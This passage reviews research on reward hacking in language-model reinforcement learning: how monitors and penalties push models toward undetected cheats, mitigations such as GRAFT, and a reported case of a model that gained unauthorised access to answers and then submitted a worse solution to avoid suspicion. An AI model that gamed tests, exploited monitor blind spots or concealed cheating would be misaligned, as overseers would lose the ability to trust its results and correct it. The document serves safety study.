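Theoretical work suggests that reward-seeking might spread because working out what the grader rewards can help on every task, whereas a trick that exploits one test helps only on tasks with that test. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely to win out, even if it starts out rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) turns such arguments into a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such a framework could help separate the effects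 of penalties and rewards, which the o3 experiment leaves combined.

### Whether penalising cheating removes it

A developer who finds agents cheating can add a monitor (a program or model that reads each run and flags suspected cheating) and give flagged runs a lower reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the monitor misses some kinds of cheating.

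Qwen3-8B was trained on a number puzzle. The model had to return a solution as code, along with a test function copied from the prompt, and it earned the reward if the solution passed the returned test. It could cheat by returning a test that always passes, or by deleting the check that each number was used once. A monitor caught every case of the first trick and none of the second.

Without a penalty, the model used the first trick in most runs. With the penalty, it never used the first trick but used the second in about 26% of runs, up from 1.6% before reinforcement learning. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Anyone relying on the monitor would have concluded that the model had stopped cheating.

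This doesn't require the model to know about the monitor. Suppose a group of eight contains two detected cheats, one undetected cheat, one honest pass and four honest failures. Mean-centring gives these advantages:

| Treatment of detected cheats | Detected cheat | Undetected cheat | Honest pass | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded like a pass | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Scored 0 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
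| Scored −1 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Removed from the group | no gradient | +0.67 | +0.67 | −0.33 |

Every treatment that stops rewarding the detected cheats lowers the average reward, so the undetected one is reinforced more strongly. This happens even when the detected cheats are removed, which applies no penalty to them. Ward and colleagues saw the same thing in six small environments with a 135-million-parameter model. Whether they penalised the flagged runs or filtered them out, the model went on cheating, almost entirely in ways that the monitor missed. So undetected cheating can spread without a negative gradient on detected cheating. Filtering didn't remove negative gradients altogether, though, because the training still used GRPO, which could penalise honest runs that scored below the average.

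Whether a monitor misses cheats at random or always misses a particular trick matters more than the size of the penalty. If it catches a share r of cheats at random, and a caught cheat scores −λ while a missed one scores 1, the average reward for cheating is (1 − r) − rλ. Even at r = 0.2, a λ above 4 makes cheating worse than an ordinary failure, which scores 0. But if the monitor never catches a particular trick, r is 0 for that trick, and the trick earns 1 whatever λ is.

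Penalties looked better in another of their experiments, where the labels missed cheating at random rather than systematically. They trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded coding runs, half of which cheated, and labelled a random fifth of the cheating ones. Filtering out the labelled runs left a model that still cheated on more than about 5% of new tasks. Training the model to make those runs less likely instead brought the rate below that level, at the best of several penalty strengths. The two versions differ only in whether the labelled runs get a negative gradient, so this is the closest thing to a direct test of penalties on cheating. The evidence is still weak, because each method had only one training run and was tested on 99 tasks. A version trained on all the cheating runs also stayed below 5% after half of its added parameters were removed, so a low rate was easy to reach. The models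 also learned only by imitating fixed data, so they couldn't discover new ways to cheat during training.

Results with the stronger tests in Arctic-SWE also support penalties. The tests turned many rewarded exploits into failures, and the agent became better at repairing software it hadn't trained on. If it had switched to other exploits, its score on new tasks should not have improved so much. Ward and colleagues, by contrast, chose environments in which penalties would fail, and didn't measure how often penalties fail in practice.

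A separate worry is that a model may deliberately conceal its cheating. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The case shows that a model can take possible checks into account, but not that a penalty taught it to. Højmark and colleagues also warn that penalising a reward-seeking model may only update its beliefs about what graders reward, without changing its aims. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) add in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that works early in training may stop detecting cheating later.

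Their own method, GRAFT, keeps the monitor out of the reward. It adds two sets of parameters to the model. Runs that the monitor flags update only the first set, while all other runs update both, and the developers delete the first set after training. Detected cheating still earns its reward, so training puts less pressure on the model to find other tricks. On the number puzzle, the model cheated in up to 38% of runs before the deletion and almost never afterwards. Its solve rate on a version that made cheating impossible was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. In other environments, GRAFT often did worse at the intended task than a penalty did, partly because the deleted parameters can also hold useful skills.

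*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reduces cheating without using a monitor. It applies the KL penalty, which discourages drift from the reference model, only to the prompt, so the response is free to change. On three tasks where standard training led to cheating in up to 100% of runs, the rate stayed below 3% with this method.
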